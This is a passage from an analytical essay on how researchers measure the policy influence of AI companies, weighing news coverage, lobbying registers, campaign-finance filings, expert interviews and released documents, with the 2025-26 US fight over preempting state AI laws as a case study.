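Trevor Thrall's *The Myth of the Outside Strategy* (2006) found that most interest groups in the United States are seldom or never in the news. *Diversity in the News?* (2016) found that coverage in the UK, Spain and Denmark was also concentrated on a few groups. Economic groups received more coverage than citizen groups. This is some evidence against the idea that business avoids attention, but it doesn't refute it, because a trade association can be quoted weekly about the economy and still negotiate its most valuable exemption in private.

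The groups in the news may not be the ones officials listen to. In *Interest Group Access to the Bureaucracy, Parliament, and the Media*, Binderkrantz, Christiansen and Pedersen (2015) consider the possibility that reporters, politicians and civil servants admit different lobby groups because they want different things from them. A reporter may want a sharp quotation, while a civil servant drafting the audit bill wants to know how hiring software stores its records. The other possibility they consider is that the same well-resourced groups get in everywhere. Pedersen, in *Interest Groups across Political Arenas*, combined Danish data on groups' seats on public committees, their approaches to parliament and their appearances in two national newspapers in 2009 and 2010. Binderkrantz and colleagues found that some organisations had a privileged position in the bureaucracy, parliament and the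 media alike. News coverage is a fair guide to access for those organisations, but a poor one for a group that holds committee seats and never speaks to reporters.

Matt Grossmann compared the media prominence of 1,710 Washington organisations with their participation in congressional hearings. He argued that both depend on being accepted as the obvious spokesperson for some part of the public. If so, an organisation can appear in the news often because reporters know to call it, whether or not it is changing policy.

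*Blessing or curse for advocacy?* (De Bruycker, 2019) is the most direct test. De Bruycker coded 3,557 media statements about 125 EU proposals and interviewed more than 200 people who worked on them. In his summary for the London School of Economics, he reports that taking part in news debates did not significantly affect a group's success. Groups did better when they presented their goal as good for citizens or consumers, as about 19% did. Even then, the benefit went mostly to groups that had sought coverage through press conferences or campaigns, not to those that reporters had happened to quote. He measured success separately from interviews with lobbyists and with Commission officials, and both measures gave this result.

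So ranking these groups by how often they appeared in the news would have been a poor guide to which of them got what they wanted. Coding how they described their aims would have helped more. But the study measures preference attainment, which is whether groups got what they wanted, so a goal's popularity could explain both how a group framed it and why the group succeeded.

*Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018) examined a related set of 78 proposals and found that public campaigns were not in general more or less successful than direct contact with officials. Public campaigns worked for lobbyists who had joined a coalition and whose position was already popular in the media debate. Groups with unpopular positions do better when they lobby behind the scenes, according to *David and Goliath in Brussels* (De Bruycker, 2016).

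The studies disagree about which interest groups get the policy they want. De Bruycker found that a group's resources and the type of interest it represented did not matter for success, while Dür and colleagues found that citizen groups did better than business over the same three years. De Bruycker's later work with Stevens found that resources matter a great deal. Pooling different issues may explain some of the conflict. If money helps on less prominent issues and hurts on prominent ones, a study that combines them could find no effect. The measures also differ, since one team compared each actor's position with the law and another asked lobbyists who was influential.

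These studies are all about the EU, where companies usually defend the existing rules. None found that the number of news appearances alone predicts influence.

### When the coverage is itself the influence

The best defense of news-based measures is that companies change policy partly through the news. Researchers usually distinguish two effects of coverage. Agenda-setting influences which subjects people consider important. Framing is how coverage describes a subject, which influences what people think is at stake. For example, the company is on the defensive if newspapers present Tarnwick's audit bill as a question of fairness to job applicants, but the company's opponents are on the defensive if newspapers present it as a cost to small employers.

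The Swiss inheritance tax is one example, and the American health insurers' campaign against President Clinton's health plan in the 1990s is another. The insurers ran television advertisements that became news. *Interest Groups in the Information Age*, a textbook chapter, credits the advertisements' emphasis on high cost and big government with contributing to the plan's defeat. In cases like these, articles that repeat a company's argument record part of how it won.

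Each step from coverage to policy can fail. Birhane and colleagues cite a review of climate activism that found strong evidence of effects on public opinion and media coverage but only moderate evidence of effects on voting and on how politicians communicate. The effects of corporate campaigns may also weaken at each step.

To show that the argument "regulation stifles innovation" moved from companies to officials, a researcher would need to know when each side first used it. News stories are a poor source for these dates because reporters may quote a minister in March on a view she first expressed at a hearing the previous year. Speeches, hearing transcripts and company submissions are better sources.

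Birhane and colleagues write that the "red tape" framing tends to precede more explicit calls for deregulation by senior officials. This describes how officials' own arguments developed, so it doesn't show that those arguments began with companies.

Even when companies spoke first, officials might have come to the same view without them. A comparison group helps estimate how much difference the companies made. Suppose 10% of officials use the innovation argument at the start of a year. By the end, 40% of those who met AI companies use it, and so do 30% of similar officials who did not. Use rose 20 points among officials who had no meetings, so the meetings account for at most about 10 points of the 30-point rise among those who did.

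The 10-point estimate could be too high or too low. Companies choose whom to meet, and if they choose officials who are already moving toward their view, the meetings will seem more persuasive than they were. But some officials who had no meeting may have picked up the argument from newspapers that quoted the companies. The comparison would then leave out the influence that a news-based measure is meant to capture.

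Unusual details are easier to trace to a source than common phrases. Thousands of people have said that regulation stifles innovation, but few would come up with the same odd statistic independently. In December 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, had estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion. An official who cites that figure almost certainly got it from the association, directly or through the press. But the official may have already made a decision and then looked for a number to support it.

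### The campaign to stop US states regulating AI

The trade body's estimate was part of a US campaign to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The campaign is a useful test because its main results are public. Birhane and colleagues' count doesn't cover it, because their search windows closed in March 2025, before the main fights in Congress. The table shows what a count of articles would probably have suggested at each date.

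| Date | Event | What a count would probably suggest | Immediate effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill | Strong corporate influence | None |
| 2 December 2025 | House majority leader signals that a similar measure will not go into the defence bill | Strong corporate influence | None |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | Strong corporate influence | No law repealed, but federal agencies must challenge some of them |
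| 4 June 2026 | Two House members publish a bipartisan draft bill | Mixed: limits on states, duties for companies | None unless Congress passes it |
| September 2026 | Senators negotiate another bill | Some influence, direction unclear | None unless Congress passes it |

The first fight began with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, championed by Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Major AI companies, including Google, supported moving AI regulation out of the states' hands. Cruz's committee published a collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, in which the National Association of Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork of AI regulations that could stifle innovation". In coverage of this campaign, coders would have found lobbying, two of the common narratives and perhaps government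 adopting industry framing.

The endorsements are weak evidence that companies had persuaded Cruz. The manufacturers may have pressed for the provision earlier in private, but their published praise came after he and his colleagues had put it forward. The industry was also divided over the moratorium. In June 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued against it in the *New York Times*.

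On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it (Insurance Journal, 2025). A researcher who measured influence by counting that week's articles would have recorded a peak in the same week the provision was defeated.

The vote tally is also misleading, in the opposite direction. The 99 votes to remove the measure included that of Cruz, its main sponsor, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) explains that negotiators had by then cut the moratorium to five years and limited it to states that wanted money from a $500 million federal fund. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) attributes the opposition to Republicans who valued their states' AI laws or worried about popular internet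 grants. The vote came after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, abandoned a compromise with Cruz, and a weaker moratorium might have passed if that compromise had held.

Culpepper's theory fits this part of the story quite well. The measure was a small part of a huge tax and spending bill and might have passed with little notice. Instead, more than 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against it, and after the vote Arkansas's Republican governor celebrated a win over "big tech". But attention may not have caused the defeat, because Republican senators had their own reasons to object, and their objections helped make the measure news.

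In November, House Republican leaders considered attaching a similar measure to the annual defence bill, as Alvarez (2025) describes in a report for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the measure. Congress was almost certain to pass that bill too. On 2 December, the day S&P Global published the $600 billion estimate, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) described a powerful coalition of tech companies that appeared to have failed despite support from the White House's AI chief.

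Nine days later, the president signed an executive order that gave the campaign part of what Congress had refused it. The order directs several federal agencies to challenge and pre-empt state AI laws, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). It also restricts some states' access to federal money, including broadband funds, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes. This restriction resembles the funding condition that senators had removed in July.

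An article count would have shown high activity on both 2 and 11 December, although the campaign failed on the first date and partly succeeded on the second. The title filter that Birhane and colleagues used could also have distorted the comparison. Bloomberg Government's headline about the failure contains none of their 17 terms, whereas the law firm's headline about the order contains "policy". If Reuters had used the same two headlines, the filter would have kept only the article about the order.

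It is unclear how far companies caused the order. Trump had publicly attacked state overregulation of AI in November, and he and Cruz both supported a moratorium, so he might have signed a similar order without any lobbying. But companies may have shaped his view, or their campaign may have decided the order's timing or wording. The order was highly visible, which fits poorly with the idea that business wins only when few people are watching. A president can sign an order without a majority in Congress.

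Researchers also need to describe the outcome accurately. Birhane and colleagues refer in their introduction to an executive order "banning state-level AI regulations". The December order directed agencies to act against such laws and put pressure on states, but it did not ban them. Coding the order as a ban would overstate what the campaign had gained.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced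 AI. Companies would get a shorter pause than the ten years first proposed, along with new duties, and counting tactics can't show how to weigh the pause against the duties.

The Senate negotiations reported in September were over a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of certain models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That article summarised a Reuters story whose sources included a lobbyist involved in the talks. Coders could reasonably have labelled the Reuters story as lobbying, but the negotiators had not published any text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which provisions, if any, the lobbyist had changed.

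## What lobbying registers and meeting logs record

A lobbying register is an official list of organisations that lobby, and a meeting log is a published record of officials' meetings with outside organisations. Reporters choose which lobbying to write about, but disclosure rules require companies or officials to report certain kinds of contact whether or not it is newsworthy. Registers and logs measure activity or access, not influence, but the rules define who has to appear in them, so a researcher knows what a complete count should contain.

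| Record | Who files it | Main contents | How often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US quarterly lobbying report | Lobbying firms, and organisations that employ lobbyists | Fees or spending, subjects, offices contacted, lobbyists' names | Every quarter | Up to $200,000 per violation, or prosecution |
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations that lobby EU institutions | Goals, laws of interest, staff, approximate yearly spending | At least once a year | Removal from the register |
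| European Commission meeting lists | Commissioners, their advisers and senior officials | Date, organisation, subject | Within about two weeks of a meeting | None for the organisation |
| UK ministerial meeting lists | Government departments | Minister, date, organisation, purpose | Usually every quarter | No fine |
| UK Register of Consultant Lobbyists | Firms that lobby ministers or top civil servants for paying clients | Names of clients | Every quarter | Fines of up to £7,500 |

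The US penalty is the heaviest. *The $33 Million Penalty for Lobbying Disclosure Violations* (Davidson, 2013) describes a suit in which prosecutors accused one lobbying firm of 165 violations, which at $200,000 each could in theory have cost it $33 million. But enforcement can be slow. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by Congress's spending watchdog, reports that prosecutors received 12,391 referrals for missing reports covering 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, the lobbyists in about 46% of those cases had filed. Many of the unresolved cases concern people who no longer lobby for the firm.

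The EU register is formally voluntary and does not rely on fines, but an organisation must register to meet a commissioner. The UK register is much narrower, covering only hired consultants. If Tarnwick sends its own head of policy to lobby a minister, the register will not record it, although the minister's department should list the meeting. If Tarnwick hires a consultancy, the register will name Tarnwick as a client but will not give the fee or the subject.

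### One company's quarterly report, field by field

The US form is the most detailed of these records. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which the AI company filed for April to June 2026, is fuller than most.

| Field | What Anthropic entered | What the form leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Second quarter of 2026, signed on 20 July | The date of any contact |
| Spending | $1.97 million | How much went on each subject |
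| General issues | Seven codes: computing, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour | A code for AI, which does not exist |
| Specific issues | 25 lines under computing, including 12 numbered bills | Whether the company wanted each bill passed, changed or dropped |
| Offices contacted | House, Senate, White House, Commerce and Treasury | Which officials, and how many times |
| Lobbyists | Seven names | Who spoke to whom |

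The spending figure is a rounded estimate for the whole quarter. The company chooses one of three accounting methods, two of which use the tax code's definitions of lobbying, so different companies' totals may not cover the same activities.

Anthropic entered the same 25 lines under both the computing and science codes, so a researcher who added up the entries for each code would count most of this lobbying at least twice.

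One of the subjects is Pentagon procurement, but the Pentagon is not among the offices Anthropic listed. The company may have raised it only with Congress and the White House. Or its staff may have spoken to Pentagon officials whom the law does not cover, in which case the form would be correct but omit the contact.

The form also has a space beside each lobbyist's name for past government jobs, and it is blank for all seven people. Some of them may still have worked in government. GAO explains that lobbyists have to disclose such jobs only when a company registers them or first adds them to a report, so a researcher has to find the earlier filing. GAO estimates that about 22% of reports may not disclose these jobs properly, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points.

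Several lines mention export controls, but the form has no field for the reason a company lobbied. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives one. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, its models went offline, and the company rushed to negotiate. A reader with only the form could not tell whether "export controls" meant that dispute, the sale of AI chips abroad, or both.

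Other companies write much less on their forms. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, reports spending of $890,000, lists subjects as brief as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", and names no bills. During that quarter, an attempt to add limits on state AI laws to the defence bill failed, and the president issued an executive order against such laws. OpenAI listed the White House among the offices it contacted, but its wording is too general to show whether its lobbyists discussed the order. If a researcher ranked companies by the number of bills they reported, Anthropic would have 12 and OpenAI none, and much of the difference would come from how they fill in the forms.

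### How researchers count AI lobbying

There is no code for AI, so researchers have to search the free text. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres, along with variants such as "large language model". They found 3,570 people who had lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 people in 2022.

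The rate of growth depends on what is counted. The number of lobbyists rose by 168% in those three years, while the number of clients, meaning companies and groups that pay for lobbying, more than tripled from 304 to 1,024. The number of lobbyist-client pairings grew by 265%, to 6,110 in 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count pairings, because a lobbyist who goes from five AI clients to ten is doing more AI lobbying but still counts as one person. That is reasonable, but a pairing counts the same whether the lobbyist mentions AI once among twenty subjects or works only on AI.

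Keyword searches can miss AI lobbying or exaggerate its growth. Tanglis and O'Grady warn that some companies that wrote "energy infrastructure" were probably lobbying about data centres. Conversely, if Tarnwick described its subject as "automated hiring tools" in 2021 and "AI in hiring" in 2025, it would look like a new AI lobbyist although its work was the same. AI lobbying has almost certainly grown, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had no federal lobbyists four years ago, but some of the measured rise may come from relabelling.

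Spending on AI lobbying is harder to estimate than the number of lobbyists, because each report gives one total for all subjects, and anyone estimating AI spending has to decide how much of that total to include. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Government analysis that found more than $53 million in AI-related lobbying revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier.

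These two figures are hard to reconcile. A 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025. If the whole year came to $130 million, the other three quarters averaged only about $30 million each, even though the number of AI lobbyists grew that year. The two totals probably cover different sets of filings, so researchers should not combine them into one trend.

Other groups avoid the problem by reporting whole lobbying budgets. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that 11 large technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million from January to June 2026 (the subtitle wrongly says April to June), 10% more than a year earlier. Meta spent the most in the second quarter, nearly $6 million, and again led the big technology firms in the third, with $5.9 million, according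 to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). But Meta also lobbies on issues such as children's online safety, so its budget is a poor measure of its AI lobbying.

For companies whose main business is AI, the whole lobbying budget is a better guide, though two groups can reach different totals. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies and quarter add up to $4.42 million.

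The gap may come from double counting. A company that employs its own lobbyists includes payments to outside firms in its reported expenses, and those firms report the same money as income. If Tarnwick spends $300,000 on its own staff and $200,000 on an outside firm, it reports $500,000. Adding the firm's report gives $700,000, which counts the $200,000 twice. Project On Government Oversight may have counted such payments twice, or it may have included something else that Issue One left out.

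### What the rules leave out

A register is complete only for the activity its rules cover. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person is a lobbyist for a client if that client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of their work for the client in any three-month period. An organisation does not have to register if it employs no such person or spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter.

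The time test leaves out many people who influence policy as part of another job. Tarnwick could employ ten policy staff who each spend 15% of their time lobbying, the equivalent of one and a half full-time lobbyists, without having to register. Its chief executive could meet a senator every month without being a lobbyist under the law, because the meetings would take up so little of the working year.

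The law also covers only some officials, including members of Congress and their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and political appointees in the agencies. It leaves out most career officials. If a career official at the Labor Department were drafting a rule on hiring software, Tarnwick could call that official every day and none of the calls would count as a lobbying contact.

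Tanglis and O'Grady give an example from energy policy. Data centre companies have turned their attention to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity markets, and to the stakeholder process that shapes its rules. A consulting firm founded by Rich Glick, a former chairman of the commission, represents an industry group, the Data Center Coalition, in that process for one large regional market. None of this work appears in the lobbying data. The federal lobbying register also doesn't cover lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed many of the AI laws that companies oppose.

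A company can also avoid disclosure by paying someone else to make its argument. Suppose Tarnwick funds a think tank that publishes a report against yearly audits. If nobody at the think tank contacts an official, there is no lobbying to declare, even if every legislator reads the report.

Lobbying registers and meeting lists also omit individual informal messages. In the United States, a text message to a senator about a bill is a lobbying contact, but the quarterly form has no space for individual contacts, so the message isn't listed separately. Meeting lists in the UK and at the European Commission do record individual events, but they leave out text messages because these don't count as meetings. Researchers can sometimes obtain such messages through freedom of information requests.

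GAO's audit checks what lobbyists report but does not test for any of these omissions, so it doesn't show how much they leave out. Its auditors took a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and asked the lobbyists for documents to support what they had written. They estimate that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94% of reports, and all the named lobbyists in 80%. This is good evidence that most of what people report is accurate. However, the law doesn't require GAO to look for organisations that failed to register, or to check whether the reported lobbying was all that took place.

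The European Court of Auditors was more critical of the EU's register. Its special report, published on 17 April 2024, found that the register gave useful information about interest groups but allowed some lobbying to go unnoticed, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors points out shortcomings of EU's Transparency Register*. Jorg Kristijan Petrovič, the auditor responsible, wanted the EU to strengthen the register so that it did not become a "paper tiger". In the Reuters report *EU auditors say lobbyists can easily slip under bloc's radar*, Noestlinger puts the finding more strongly, writing that lobbyists can easily bypass the rules.

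Table.Media's *Court of Auditors* (2024) explains that a non-governmental organisation with outside donors could avoid disclosing its finances in the register by claiming to represent only its own interests or those of its members. If AI companies funded such a group, a researcher could find it in the register and still not know who funded its lobbying.

Publication also takes time. Anthropic signed its second-quarter report on 20 July, so a meeting on 1 April stayed out of the public record for 110 days, and the report did not give the meeting's date. A legislature can amend and pass a bill in less time. The European Commission's meeting lists appear within weeks and include dates, so a researcher can check whether a company met an official before or after a draft changed.

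### Election money

Companies and their executives can also spend money to influence who makes policy, and campaign-finance filings record part of that spending. Federal political committees report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, with names, dates and amounts. These committees include super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

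The Campaign Legal Center, which favours tighter campaign-finance laws, found in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include Anthropic, OpenAI, OpenAI executives Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

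The total combines donors who want different things. In February 2026, Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The pledge was meant to strengthen opposition to Leading the Future, a super PAC that planned to spend $125 million on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. Adding the two sums shows how much AI money is in politics, but not how strongly it influences policy in either direction.

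Some of the money went to what Campaign Legal Center calls "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without revealing their donors. If Tarnwick gave $5 million to such a group and the group passed it to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing would name the group, not Tarnwick. A researcher could count Tarnwick's gift only if someone disclosed it, for example if Tarnwick announced it. The industry's true total is therefore probably higher than $180 million, but the filings don't show how much higher.

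Smaller gifts are easier to trace but harder to attribute to a company. Anthropic set up a political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Employees fund it voluntarily, with a legal limit of $5,000 each per year, and it plans to support candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Because the money comes from employees, a researcher has to decide whether to count it as the company's.

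Registered lobbyists and the organisations that employ them must also report certain political contributions twice a year. GAO compared 160 of these reports with the Federal Election Commission's database and estimated that 7% of all such reports omitted at least one contribution. This is a stronger test than GAO's audit of quarterly reports, because it used a record that the lobbyists had not written.

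### Which tactics each source can detect

Official records and news articles cover different parts of the taxonomy that Birhane and colleagues used to code the news. The US records can detect five of its 27 mechanisms, three of them only in part.

| Mechanism | Where it appears | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Quarterly lobbying reports | Contacts below the thresholds or with officials whom the law does not cover |
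| Political contributions | Campaign-finance filings and half-yearly contribution reports | The original donors to dark money groups |
| Revolving door | Past government jobs of registered lobbyists | Former officials in other company jobs, and company staff who join the government |
| Sponsoring events | Half-yearly reports of certain event payments linked to officials | Sponsorship of academic conferences and most industry events |
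| Corralling smaller firms to oppose a policy | Organisations that help pay for and direct another organisation's lobbying | Informal persuasion, and firms that only lend their names |

The table excludes private meetings because, in the taxonomy, that label applies only to contact that transparency laws do not cover. If the law expanded to cover such a meeting, the meeting would be classified as lobbying.

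Lobbying registers and meeting logs have no field for the six ways of eluding the law. They also miss nine of the ten mechanisms of epistemic and discourse influence, such as hyping technologies and undermining risks. Birhane and colleagues found that eluding the law and epistemic and discourse influence were the most common categories in the news, so the records can neither confirm nor contradict that ranking. For most of the taxonomy, news and leaked or released documents are the only practical sources.

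For lobbying, the news count can be compared directly with disclosures, and it is a poor measure. Tanglis and O'Grady found 821 companies and groups that had reported lobbying on AI in 2024 alone. The Reuters sample, which includes articles from 2023, 2024 and 2025, contains two articles with lobbying. The units differ, since one source counts clients and the other counts articles. But a reader who relied on the Reuters sample would think lobbying was one of the rarer tactics, when hundreds of organisations were reporting it every quarter.

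Registers and news coverage can also show different trends. The number of AI lobbyists rose by 40% between 2023 and 2024, while the number of mechanisms per Reuters article stayed about the same. The two trends are compatible because an average per article need not rise when lobbying increases. The register is the better source for whether companies are lobbying more.

Register counts are also easier to repeat. Two people who search the same filings for the same words will get the same total, whereas the coders of the news articles often disagreed at first. But totals are comparable only if the search terms stay the same. Public Citizen's 2026 report on AI lobbying included data centres, unlike its 2024 report, so it gives higher figures for the years both reports cover.

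News coverage is a much better source than lobbying filings on what a company wanted. Issue One reports that Meta tried to insert language into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry legal immunity from claims about children's safety and privacy. A quarterly filing would show at most that Meta had lobbied on the bill. A researcher measuring influence needs to know what a company asked for to tell whether it got it.

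Registers and news coverage work well together if the researcher starts with the register. A researcher could take the 12 numbered bills on Anthropic's form, search for coverage of each one, and record what the company asked for. Reporters would still decide which requests became public, but not which bills were in the sample. For bills with no coverage, the researcher would at least know that information about the company's requests was missing. A register can also be the second list in a two-source estimate of unreported events.

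Neither source records whether lobbying changed policy. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, and that June the government imposed export controls on it. The lobbying filing does not show whether the spending failed to prevent the controls, rose because of them, or helped the company avoid something worse.

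## What interviews and released documents add

Lobbying filings leave out what a company asked for and how officials replied. The people involved may know both, and officials sometimes keep written records of them. Political scientists use this evidence in two ways. They measure attributed influence by asking insiders or experts who they think had influence. In process tracing, they follow one demand from a company to an official and then to the text of a law.

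### Asking who mattered

Researchers can ask lobby groups to rate their own influence or that of other groups, or they can ask outside experts. Dür points out that such surveys are fairly simple to run and can cover every channel of influence. For example, an official might say her ministry softened the audit bill because it feared that Tarnwick would move its offices abroad. No meeting log or newspaper would contain that information.

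But the answers are perceptions, and people have reasons to distort them. A trade association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, while a company may understate its own to avoid provoking opponents. Dür reports that on EU trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has far more influence than they do, and business lobbyists complain of the opposite. An expert rating a group's overall influence may also be thinking mainly of one famous case. Even an accurate rating doesn't show what the group changed in the law.

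### Seventeen interviews about AI policy

The most relevant study for AI, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), draws on 17 interviews with experts, held in January and February 2024 and mostly about the United States. The interviewers asked about channels of influence, not about particular companies. They found experts through government and civil society institutions, published lists, web searches and personal referrals. They sought people with different backgrounds and political views, but did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

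Of the 17 interviews, two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics or other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The interviewer showed each expert a table of 15 channels and asked whether any were missing and which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Nearest match in the news count |
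|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Epistemic and discourse influence, the most common category |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 | Lobbying, in 2 of 75 Reuters articles, and private meetings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research and education |
| Information management, such as withholding facts from officials | 9 | Undermining risks, in part |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 | None |
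| Media capture | 7 | None |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Political contributions |
| Private threats | 0 | Economic coercion of government |
| Not on the list | – | Elusion of law, the second most common category |

These numbers count the interviews in which an expert called a channel important, so they do not measure how often companies use it or how well it works. The difference between 15 and 13 is too small to mean much, since replacing two interviewees could have reversed it.

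Wei and colleagues say the transcript coders agreed very closely, but they give no figure. The omission matters less here than it did for the news articles, because the experts often chose from the same list that the coders used.

Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many worried about industry's influence. They spoke in early 2024, before the fights in Congress over state AI laws, and might answer differently now.

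### Why the two rankings differ

Both rankings put shaping the debate first but differ on lobbying and law-breaking. Neither has to be wrong, because a congressional staffer who meets lobbyists every week will call advocacy important, even though routine meetings seldom become news. Information management is even harder to report, because journalists would have to find out what an official was never told.

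Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies categorise conduct. Wei and colleagues' list has no entry for breaking the law, although their interviewees brought it up. One said that technology companies had been allowed to break long-standing rules, sometimes for ten years. Another described companies following Uber, which disrupted taxi regulation until officials had to legalise its service. Wei and colleagues discuss these remarks under weak enforcement, which they treat as a possible outcome of capture, while Birhane and colleagues treat similar conduct as a mechanism. The two studies could therefore classify the same event differently.

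The agreement about shaping the debate only modestly supports either study, because policy experts read the news too. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Bloomberg had already reported the story, and both may have read it there. Their mentions would be strong confirmation if each had learned of it first-hand.

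### Following a demand through to a law

To trace a process, a researcher lists the steps that must have happened if the company caused the outcome and looks for evidence of each. This usually means checking what the company wanted, whom it contacted, how officials responded and how closely the final text matched the request.

Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the role of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a lobby group, in the Single European Act. Cowles pointed to the group's access to decision-makers, to its ideas reappearing in their decisions and to the timing of its campaign. This evidence is relevant, but someone could accept all of it and still think that governments already wanted the treaty.

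The method's main strength is that a researcher who knows one decision well can test other explanations for it and challenge doubtful answers in interviews. However, evidence for some steps is often missing, which is its main weakness. If Tarnwick changed a minister's mind in a phone call that nobody wrote down, a strict researcher will find no influence.

Researchers can also disagree about what the evidence shows. Dür describes a study by Michalowitz of an oil industry forum that opposed an EU compensation fund for oil spills. The EU did not set up the fund, and the forum managed to move decisions to the international level. Michalowitz concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group should count as highly influential if it achieved its aims. But his test measures preference attainment, and governments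 might have made the same decision without the forum.

### What the files on the Digital Services Act contain

Researchers can request some documents under freedom of information laws. In *Platform lobbying*, Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024) used emails, minutes and memos from such requests to study the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle users' content. They also used the EU lobbying register, press coverage from Politico and Euractiv, and research by campaign groups. They looked for five strategies: direct access to officials, coalition building, mobilising users, public relations and funding.

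Released documents can reveal refused meeting requests, which meeting lists omit because they record only meetings that took place. One email shows that the European Holiday Home Association, which represents the short-term rental industry, asked to meet Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president. Her office declined "due to agenda constraints" and offered a meeting with a more junior member of staff, although Vestager did meet Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

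Gorwa and colleagues also expected platforms to mobilise their users against the law, for example through notifications, but found no sign of this. This lack of evidence is informative because millions of people would have seen such a notification and someone would almost certainly have reported it. A lack of evidence about private phone calls would be much less informative.

They did not try to show that lobbying changed the law, and they suspect that this may be impossible. The consultation alone drew 2,863 responses, and the final negotiations took place behind closed doors. Kausche and Weiss, in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance*, make a stronger claim about the same law, that platforms prevailed by quietly shaping the options available to policymakers. That claim is harder to document, since the best evidence would concern options that officials never wrote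 down. Case studies can also show that companies have less power than people assumed. *Saving the internet*, a study of platforms' lobbying on copyright, concludes that early claims about the platforms' power were exaggerated.

### Documents from campaigners

Campaigners such as Corporate Europe Observatory obtain and publish much of the evidence on EU lobbying. Gorwa and colleagues value the work of such groups but warn that they focus more on controversies where companies seem to have won than on lobbying that failed.

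Campaigners choose which documents to request and which to highlight, so the published cases are a poor guide to how often lobbying works. This selection does not make the documents themselves unreliable, because an official's minutes are the same whoever requested them.

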